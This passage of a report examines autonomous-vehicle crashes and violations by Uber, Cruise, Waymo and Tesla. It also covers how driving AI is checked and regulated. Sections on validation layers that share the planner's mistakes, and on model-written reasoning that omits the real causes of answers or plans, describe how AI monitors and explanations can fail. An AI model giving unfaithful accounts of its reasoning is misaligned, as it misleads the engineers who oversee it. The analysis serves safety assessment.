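| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but the perception software kept changing her category. After each change, the software ignored her earlier positions when it predicted her path. Those positions would have shown that she was crossing, since at a normal walking pace she would have moved about 6 metres sideways between the times in the table's first and last rows. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

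The car's planning software then made the crash worse. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to keep false alarms from causing sudden braking. When the delay began, the car was about 23 metres from Herzberg. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to roughly 15.

The operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the company's safety culture and government policies on testing among the issues investigators examined.

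A person pushing a bicycle may have been rare in the classifier's training data, so distribution shift is a plausible explanation for some of the failure. But distribution shift would not explain the discarded positions or the delay, because Uber's engineers had designed the software to work that way.

### The Cruise crash in 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

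Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. They found that the perception software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian, although a side camera still showed her legs. The planner therefore followed its rule for side impacts, which was to pull over rather than stay where it was.

People trapped under cars are presumably very rare in training data, so distribution shift is a plausible cause here too. However, a rule to stay still after an impact whenever a nearby pedestrian was unaccounted for would have prevented the second injury, even if the car didn't recognise this exact situation.

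Cruise's first written report to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Its employees played videos of the crash in meetings with officials but did not point this out, and connection problems sometimes interrupted the videos. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business a month later.

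### Waymo and the school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus, is extended. Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule, both before and after the company repaired the software.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new way of predicting other road users' intentions |
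| 22 September | A Waymo drives round a stopped bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker gives a wrong answer |
| 25 March | Another Waymo passes a bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

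NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta. The car approached the right side of the bus from a side street, stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and drove along its whole left side. It passed near children who were getting off, and then passed the extended stop arm.

Waymo first suggested a perception problem, telling reporters that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* This could explain why the car set off, but not why it continued past the stop arm on the other side.

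Waymo explains the violations more fully in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature predated the new prediction method, which sometimes caused the software to classify a waiting Waymo as blocking the bus. The car then moved off to clear the road.

Suppose a car drives off to make way for a bus when it estimates the chance that the bus driver wants to move at above 0.3. If the old method gave 0.1 for a bus picking up children and the new one gives 0.4, the car now drives off, even though the threshold hasn't changed. Engineers who tested the predictor and the threshold separately could miss this.

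By this account, the car's perception system worked well enough for it to slow or stop. The prediction system made the first mistake, and the planning system then gave clearing the road priority over waiting for the children. The explanation does not support distribution shift as the cause, because the change was in the software rather than the buses. Schools had just returned from the summer holidays, which would have increased encounters with buses, but Waymo's engineers reported a higher rate of violations.

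It is unclear from the filing whether the new predictor was a neural network. In the general description of its system, covered earlier, Waymo says it uses a neural network for prediction, so the fault was probably in a learned component.

#### The violations and Waymo's response

The Austin school district documented 19 violations in a letter to Waymo. In one, quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car passed the bus "while the student was still in the road". CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus* reports 20 violations in Austin by 5 December and six more cases in Atlanta. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the software fault, all from incidents between 25 September and 14 November. Some violations may have had another cause, and not every violation leads to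 a citation, so the counts need not match.

Waymo's own monitoring detected its first known case on 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident. Engineers found the cause in October, and the first cars received the fix on 5 November. Before Waymo filed the recall, its safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo believed the fix was sufficient, so it refused a request from Texas school authorities to suspend its service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

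The fault had caused no collisions when Waymo filed the recall. But a car that passes a school bus loading children depends entirely on detecting a child in time, and drivers are required to stop because they sometimes fail to see one.

#### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

The next well-documented violation happened differently. At about 7.55 on a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo in Austin met an oncoming school bus that had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is based partly on video.

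The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent its remote-assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Four human drivers had passed the bus while the Waymo waited, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it, but nobody crashed.

Five human drivers also broke the law at this bus. That doesn't excuse the Waymo, but it matters for any comparison with people, because an automated count of violations would record the Waymo's and could easily leave out the other five.

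Perception had been uncertain enough for the car to request help, and waiting was the right decision. The immediate error was the worker's. The planner then acted on the answer, although the car could still have treated the "No" as fallible evidence. Suppose the car's own sensors put the chance of active signals at 90%, and remote workers answer correctly 98% of the time in both cases. The chance that the signals are active after a "No" is

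(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.16

A 16% chance that children are boarding is a good reason to keep waiting or to ask a second worker. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered "No" or how the answer affected the car's decision, and it has not determined a probable cause. Nothing in the preliminary account supports distribution shift as an explanation. The weather was good, and school buses are common on weekday mornings.

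#### Did the repair work?

Two days later, another Waymo passed an Austin school bus serving pupils with special needs. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports a further case on 25 March. Phil Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, had already concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he expected the NTSB's final report to take one to two years.

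In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query could lead to another recall, but opening it does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

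"Most" is hard to interpret without the numbers, and the total is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period from then to the end of March lasted about 19 weeks. Suppose NHTSA counted 100 incidents over those 28 weeks:

| Incidents before the fix was complete | Incidents afterwards | Weekly rate before | Weekly rate afterwards |
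|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.1 | 4.7 |

Most incidents in both rows come after the fix, but the rate falls by about two-fifths in the first row and more than quadruples in the second. A fair comparison would also have to account for school holidays, the growth in Waymo's mileage, and schools watching more closely once the problem was public.

Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Austin's school district had counted 20 incidents in roughly the first 15 weeks of the previous school year. At that rate, there would have been about 16 in the first 12 weeks of the new one. No incidents would be strong evidence that later updates worked, if the district was still recording violations as carefully and Waymo was driving as much near its buses. However, the claim is Waymo's own, and a car can pass a bus illegally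 without receiving a citation.

#### What the case shows about repairing a learned behaviour

The November fix changed the software's priorities so that a car would no longer move out of a bus's way when it should stay still. The fix may have worked as intended, but on 12 January the car apparently drove on because of the remote answer, which the fix was not designed to correct. Removing one cause of a violation therefore does not show that the violation will stop.

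Testing for every cause is much harder. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with school buses takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Waymo began installing the fix six days after deciding to release it. A simulator can supply thousands of encounters in that time, but the results depend on what it includes. For example, it can't reproduce the Austin case if its simulated remote workers always answer correctly.

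Retraining the predictor on more school buses could also alter its predictions about delivery vans or city buses. A fixed rule to wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm folds back is easier to check, and the change of priorities Waymo describes resembles such a rule. But the rule works only if the car detects that the signals are active, and the Austin car had to request that information.

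Waymo may have had a similar difficulty with freeway roadworks. In July it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) over how its cars drove in freeway construction zones. In November it filed another recall because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had no remedy ready for the second problem and stopped driving on American freeways. It is unclear whether the first repair failed or the second recall concerns a separate fault.

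### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was coming the other way and braked before it hit her. NHTSA's earlier summary, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes her running from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's version is probably more reliable because it had video from the school and the Waymo.

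The SUV may have hidden the girl until it was too late to stop, and if so, better recognition of children would not have helped. The car's planning is more useful to examine, and NHTSA is investigating whether it was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. The speed limit was 25 miles per hour, but the crash happened about 40 feet beyond a 15-mile-per-hour zone. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 4.1 metres to stop from 17 miles per hour and 3.2 metres from 15, not counting the distance it travels before the brakes act. Slowing below 15 for a row of cars that might hide children would have shortened the stopping distance further.

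Neither agency has found the software at fault. Nothing supports distribution shift as the cause, since queues of parents' cars are normal outside schools. A Waymo remote worker called the emergency services after the crash, and NHTSA is also examining the company's response.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes. These figures need confirmation because Head Topics is a news aggregator, and its account of the 12 January bus case contradicts the NTSB's.

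Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day. Some cars also sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and the sudden rise in requests caused delays. If staff could answer 20 requests a minute and the cars sent 30, the backlog would grow by 10 a minute. After half an hour, a new request would have 300 ahead of it and wait 15 minutes.

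On this account, perception mostly worked, but the cautious planner sent staff more requests for help than they could handle. A form of label shift is plausible, because unlit signals were familiar as isolated cases but had suddenly become common. Waymo's emergency planning was also part of the failure, since the company had set both the rule for requesting help and the number of staff.

### The inquiries into Tesla

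Most of NHTSA's inquiries into Tesla concern Level 2 systems, in which the driver's attention matters as much as the software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen the warnings that Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, gives to inattentive drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers had been too weak for the amount of control Autopilot took over. It also opened a recall query because updated cars had continued to crash. As with Waymo's school-bus incidents, crash counts after a repair mean little without the distance driven before and after it.

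In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Full Self-Driving after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Distribution shift is a more plausible cause here than in the Waymo cases, because glare and dust change what the cameras see but not how the car should respond. The cameras may also have recorded too little detail for any model to recognise the hazard. More training on dusty roads would help with distribution shift, but it wouldn't make up for missing detail, which would require Tesla to use a different sensor or have the car drive more slowly.

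NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in October 2025. It covers about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and driving against traffic. The reports are allegations until NHTSA confirms them. A car that runs a red light may have misread the signal, or detected it correctly and planned badly. In either case, the driver had a chance to brake.

The reports of Tesla robotaxis speeding near schools are also unconfirmed. If nobody was supervising those cars, driver inattention cannot explain the speeding. Investigators would need Tesla's logs to find out whether the software had the wrong speed limit or had the right one and exceeded it.

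## Who or what checks the driving system, and do the checks work?

Other software, a supervising driver or a remote worker can catch a driving model's mistake before it causes a crash. Each of these checks prevents some errors, but two checks can miss the same mistake, and companies publish almost no error rates for them. Regulators outside the United States increasingly want to examine a company's evidence before its cars drive themselves, while the American federal regulator mostly acts afterwards.

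### Software that checks the planned path

Before a Waymo car follows a path, a validation layer tests whether the path breaks a traffic law, exceeds a physical limit or risks a collision. If the planner proposed squeezing past a cyclist, for example, the layer should block the path, and the car would have to stay behind. Waymo calls the layer "independent" and a "hard backstop".

The Critic reviews driving after it has happened. It searches the logs of millions of road miles a week, and of tens of billions of simulated miles, for dangerous, illegal or uncomfortable driving. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". Because the Critic works from logs, it can only help to prevent a mistake from happening again. Waymo also uses it to check in simulation that a repair has worked.

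It is unclear how independent these checks are. Waymo describes the validation layer as separate but AI-based. It also says that the decoder that generates the car's paths produces signals for validating them, and that one foundation model underlies the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. If this shared model gave a pedestrian in a bulky costume nearly the same representation as a post, the planner might choose a path too close to the pedestrian, the validation layer might allow it, and the Critic might not flag the error in the log. Waymo does not say how much of the validation layer's input comes from the shared model.

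A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of unsafe paths that come from a mistake the layer shares, and m the share of the other unsafe paths that it misses. Then

share of unsafe paths that get through = s + (1 − s) × m

If the planner proposes an unsafe path in 1 scene out of 100,000, the results are:

| Shared mistakes, s | Other misses, m | Unsafe paths that get through |
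|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 10 million scenes |
| 20% | 1% | 1 in 481,000 scenes |
| 20% | 0.1% | 1 in 498,000 scenes |

Shared mistakes make the combined system about 21 times worse in the second row. Making the layer ten times better at everything else then hardly helps, as the third row shows.

Separately built software can share mistakes too. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, then ran every version on a million tests. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the tests, far more than independent errors would produce. Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong,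 they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate. That is a good reason to check the driving system, but a check that uses AI can hallucinate too. A fixed calculation of stopping distance cannot hallucinate, but it still needs the pedestrian's position. A check that worked directly from lidar distances, without the shared encoder, would be less likely to fail at the same time as the planner.

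The best evidence for Waymo's checks is its low rate of injury crashes, but that rate reflects the performance of the whole system. The company has not published how often the checking layer blocks a path, how many of the blocked paths were dangerous, or how many dangerous paths it allowed. Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, so the checks on traffic law either did not cover those manoeuvres or used the wrong information. Engineers could test the layer by giving it thousands of deliberately unsafe paths and corrupting the shared representation in some of the scenes.

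### The driver of a driver-assistance system

In a Level 2 car, the driver is the main check. The driver has to notice that the system is about to make a mistake and intervene, often with no warning, because a system that fails to detect a stopped lorry cannot warn the driver about it.

Most experiments study the easier task of taking over after a warning. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels 85 metres. People took longer if they were holding a phone or another device. Individual drivers vary widely. In Eriksson and Stanton's (2017) simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Drivers react faster when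 the danger is obvious, but they may also steer or brake less carefully.

A driver can watch the road and still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable system on a test track for about half an hour. The car then headed for a stationary vehicle or a large rubbish bag without braking or steering away. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor an earlier explanation of the system's limits prevented the crashes. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

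Drivers also pay less attention as they gain experience with automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Hu and colleagues (2021) gave volunteers cars for everyday use. After a month with a Volvo system that steered and controlled speed, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Only ten people drove the Volvo, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

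Driver monitoring tries to keep the driver attentive. Older systems measure small forces on the steering wheel to detect a hand, but they can't detect where the driver is looking. Newer ones use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

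European Union rules now require new cars to warn a distracted driver. Above 50 kilometres per hour, the warning must come after the driver has looked away for about 3.5 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 97 metres in that time, so the warning is better at breaking a habit of looking away than at preventing a particular crash. Cameras that watch the driver can reduce long glances at a phone, but they would not have identified the 21 drivers on the test track, who were already looking at the obstacle.

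### Remote assistance

A driverless car has no driver to warn, but it can request advice from a remote worker. In February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this practice. In their published letters, including one from the driverless-lorry developer Aurora (2026), the companies agree that the vehicle's own system normally decides what to do with the advice. They differ on whether a remote worker can ever drive the vehicle. The delays below are one-way signal times.

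| Company | What remote workers can do | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres, or approve those the car proposes | 100–140 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 miles per hour | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |

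Waymo also has a tool that lets a worker make a stopped car move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February, Waymo had never used it outside training.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars get help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). In its letter to Markey, Waymo argued that the raw number of requests means little, because its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't justify withholding how many answers changed what a car did, or what share of answers were wrong. Those figures would show how well the check works.

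Waymo's staffing sets only a loose upper limit on how often remote workers answer requests from its cars. The company had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, while its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles, but the true rate could be a hundredth of that.

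Markey's office is particularly worried about delays. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. Waymo says that a full reply takes "a matter of seconds", and in five seconds the car would travel 67 metres. The car's behaviour while it waits therefore matters much more than the speed of the connection. Under Aurora's design, a lorry that gets no reply must make itself safe, for instance by leaving the freeway.

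The companies also say that their cars reject dangerous advice. Waymo tests this before every software release, and describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. A car can reject advice that contradicts its own sensor data. But it often requests advice because that data is inconclusive, and then it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. This happened with the car in Austin that asked about a school bus and drove on after a worker wrongly answered "No". Markey's office cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances.

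In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, visited one of its centres and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guideline. Such an audit can find poor training or missing procedures, but Waymo's summary of the audit doesn't include an error rate for the remote workers' answers.

Remote driving adds its own risks. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* reports Electrek's count of crashes that happened after a remote worker had taken over a Tesla robotaxi. In the four crashes with a stated speed, the cars were moving at 0.4 to 9 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, a rubbish container, a construction barrier and a fence. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how often Tesla's workers drive the cars remotely.

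#### When many cars ask at once

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 tested remote assistance across a whole fleet, and a backlog of requests left cars stopped in the road. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, confirms that the emergency vehicle delayed for 40 minutes was an ambulance. It adds that Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. Waymo told city officials that the surge in requests also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

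Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Workers who help each car separately may then be unable to clear the street, because the cars have to move in the right order. Stopping and asking for help is sensible for one uncertain car, but it can fail when hundreds of cars do it at once.

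After a major power failure in San Francisco, Waymo promised a software update within days (*Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that the episode showed a need to regulate remote assistance (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal, 2025). Markey (2026) later asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. At the time of his office's report, there were still no federal standards for it.

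### Do explanations reveal why the car acted?

After a strange manoeuvre, engineers can probe the network's internal representations or read the explanation a vision-language model wrote, but neither is enough to establish the cause.

Suppose a car brakes, and a probe finds a pedestrian in the driving system's internal representation of the scene. The car may still have braked because of the brake lights ahead. Engineers can test this by rerunning the scene in simulation without the pedestrian. If the car still brakes as hard, the pedestrian was probably not the cause. They can also alter the internal representation directly, as researchers have done with language models, but it is harder to do this without changing something else as well.

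The reasons a driving model writes for its plans need the same kind of test. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to write their reasoning and then plan a path. Removing the reasoning changed the plans little, but removing the information about the car's own motion and route made them much worse. The models had apparently learned to plan from that information while also writing plausible reasons.

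The reasons a model gives may not depend on the camera images. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models on driving questions. The models often gave plausible answers when the images were badly degraded or missing, by relying on general knowledge and clues in the question.

The written reasoning of general-purpose models also omits real causes of their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and selected cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

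Developers can train a driving model so that its stated reasons agree with its actions. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved this agreement by 37% in Alpamayo-R1. That makes the explanations less misleading about what the car will do, but agreement is weak evidence that the stated reasons caused the actions. If a car yields in 90% of test scenes, and its text independently says "yield" in 90% of them, the two agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) with no connection between them. Researchers can test for a connection by replacing "yield to the cyclist" with "the road is clear" in the model's text and measuring whether the car's path changes. The earlier comparison of SimLingo with and without its reasoning shows that the text can affect the driving, but a sensible explanation does not show that the text affected the driving in a particular case.

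### American rules

NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and include no driving test for software. A company that installs driving software in an otherwise ordinary car does not have to show NHTSA beforehand how well the software drives. Some states add their own requirements, such as the several permits needed in California.

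Federal regulation is stricter about missing pedals than about driving ability. In September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and certified that it met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 1,000 of the vehicles the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency is examining how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable interpretation of the standards under which the Cybercab complies, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*.

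Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, applied for an exemption instead. In July NHTSA excused its car from parts of eight standards and allowed up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) highlights an unusual condition that lets NHTSA issue "Operational Authorizations" and expand them as the technology matures. This gives the agency some control over how the cars operate, but only because Zoox needed an exemption for its equipment.

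A company can change its driving software without federal approval. If a safety defect emerges, the company must recall the cars, which usually means sending them another update. NHTSA can then ask whether the update worked, as it has with Waymo and school buses. Crash reports help the agency find defects, but they arrive after the harm, and a car that obstructs an ambulance without touching anything may not lead to a report. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA wrote to developers in July that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews.

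Stricter rules are at an early stage. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards for automated driving. It is also preparing guidance on remote assistance and safety management. In July, the transportation secretary asked Congress to make safety management systems mandatory.

### Safety cases and technical standards

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as "the car does not enter a junction against a red light", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The smaller claims might be that perception identifies the signal and that the planner stops for it. The company has to write its assumptions down, so an assessor can challenge them. A safety case fails if it depends on an assumption that nobody noticed, such as that requests for remote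 help will never all arrive at once.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of two international standards that help developers decide what their safety argument should cover. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but does not recognise a pedestrian in glare. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from them, and keep searching for others until the remaining risk meets a criterion they have justified. The standard does not set an acceptable crash rate.

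Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles, developers set safety requirements for the model, derive data requirements from them, and check that the data meet those requirements. This check is straightforward for 50,000 labelled pictures of pedestrians, because developers can count how many show each type of weather, age group and distance. It is much harder for the data behind an encoder like DINOv3, which learned from 1.7 billion automatically selected images. Developers can still test the finished model against each safety requirement, but they cannot easily show what the pretraining data left out.

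Under both standards, developers should assess the effects of a change and repeat the affected work. An engineer can often trace which functions are affected by a change to hand-written code. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so repeating only some of the tests is hard to justify. Both standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires them.

### The United Nations regulation

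In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for automated driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says it is built around a safety case and a safety management system. A manufacturer must pass an audit of how it manages safety, and show that its test tools, including simulators, are credible and that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety data. After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor and report how the cars perform, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

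These requirements suit the evidence available before release, which comes mainly from simulation, track tests and the quality of the company's engineering. Their weakness is that assessors must largely decide for themselves what counts as "competent" or "unreasonable". A car could have fewer crashes than the average driver and still make mistakes no competent driver would make.

The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, member countries accept vehicles approved by any other member, so a lenient authority in one country could affect the rest. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not include this mutual acceptance. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that under the 1998 agreement, the rules take effect through each country's own lawmaking. WAM reported that the regulation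 would enter into force within about a month, but an official told AFP that this would happen in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The two dates may refer to different treaties.

An older UN regulation, No. 156, governs software updates in countries that apply the 1958 agreement. A manufacturer needs an approved process for managing updates, and must go back to the approval authority if an update affects anything the authority approved. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether it does, which is hard to do for a learned system, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed.

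### Britain, the European Union and China

| | What a company must show first | What happens when the software changes |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The car can drive itself safely and legally, and a named company takes responsibility for it | The company must keep the car up to the standard; the government can restrict or withdraw its authorisation |
| European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 | An authority audits the company's safety management, assesses its safety evidence and has the car tested | The company must obtain a new or extended approval if the change affects the approved system |
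| China, national permits for Level 3 | The ministry approves a particular model after tests, for stated roads and speeds | The ministry must approve updates to automated driving at Level 3 or above |

Britain's law aims for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with smaller passenger pilots before then. The European regulation, as adopted in 2022, allowed each manufacturer only 1,500 vehicles of each type per year.

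China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, both for limited speeds and areas. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the country is now writing mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4 that build on the UN regulation. The Chinese ministry has more control than NHTSA because it must approve updates in advance. This requirement could delay an urgent repair, and it prevents errors only if the ministry's tests include the situations that the system handles worse after the update.

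Monitoring after release can catch some of what those tests miss. If Waymo's whole fleet drove 4 million miles a week on a new release that was only as safe as human drivers, it would have about 15 injury crashes in the first week instead of the usual three, and the company would notice quickly. Deaths are too rare to reveal a problem that fast. The fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human rate. That would take about 69 weeks, and Waymo changes its software far more often than that.
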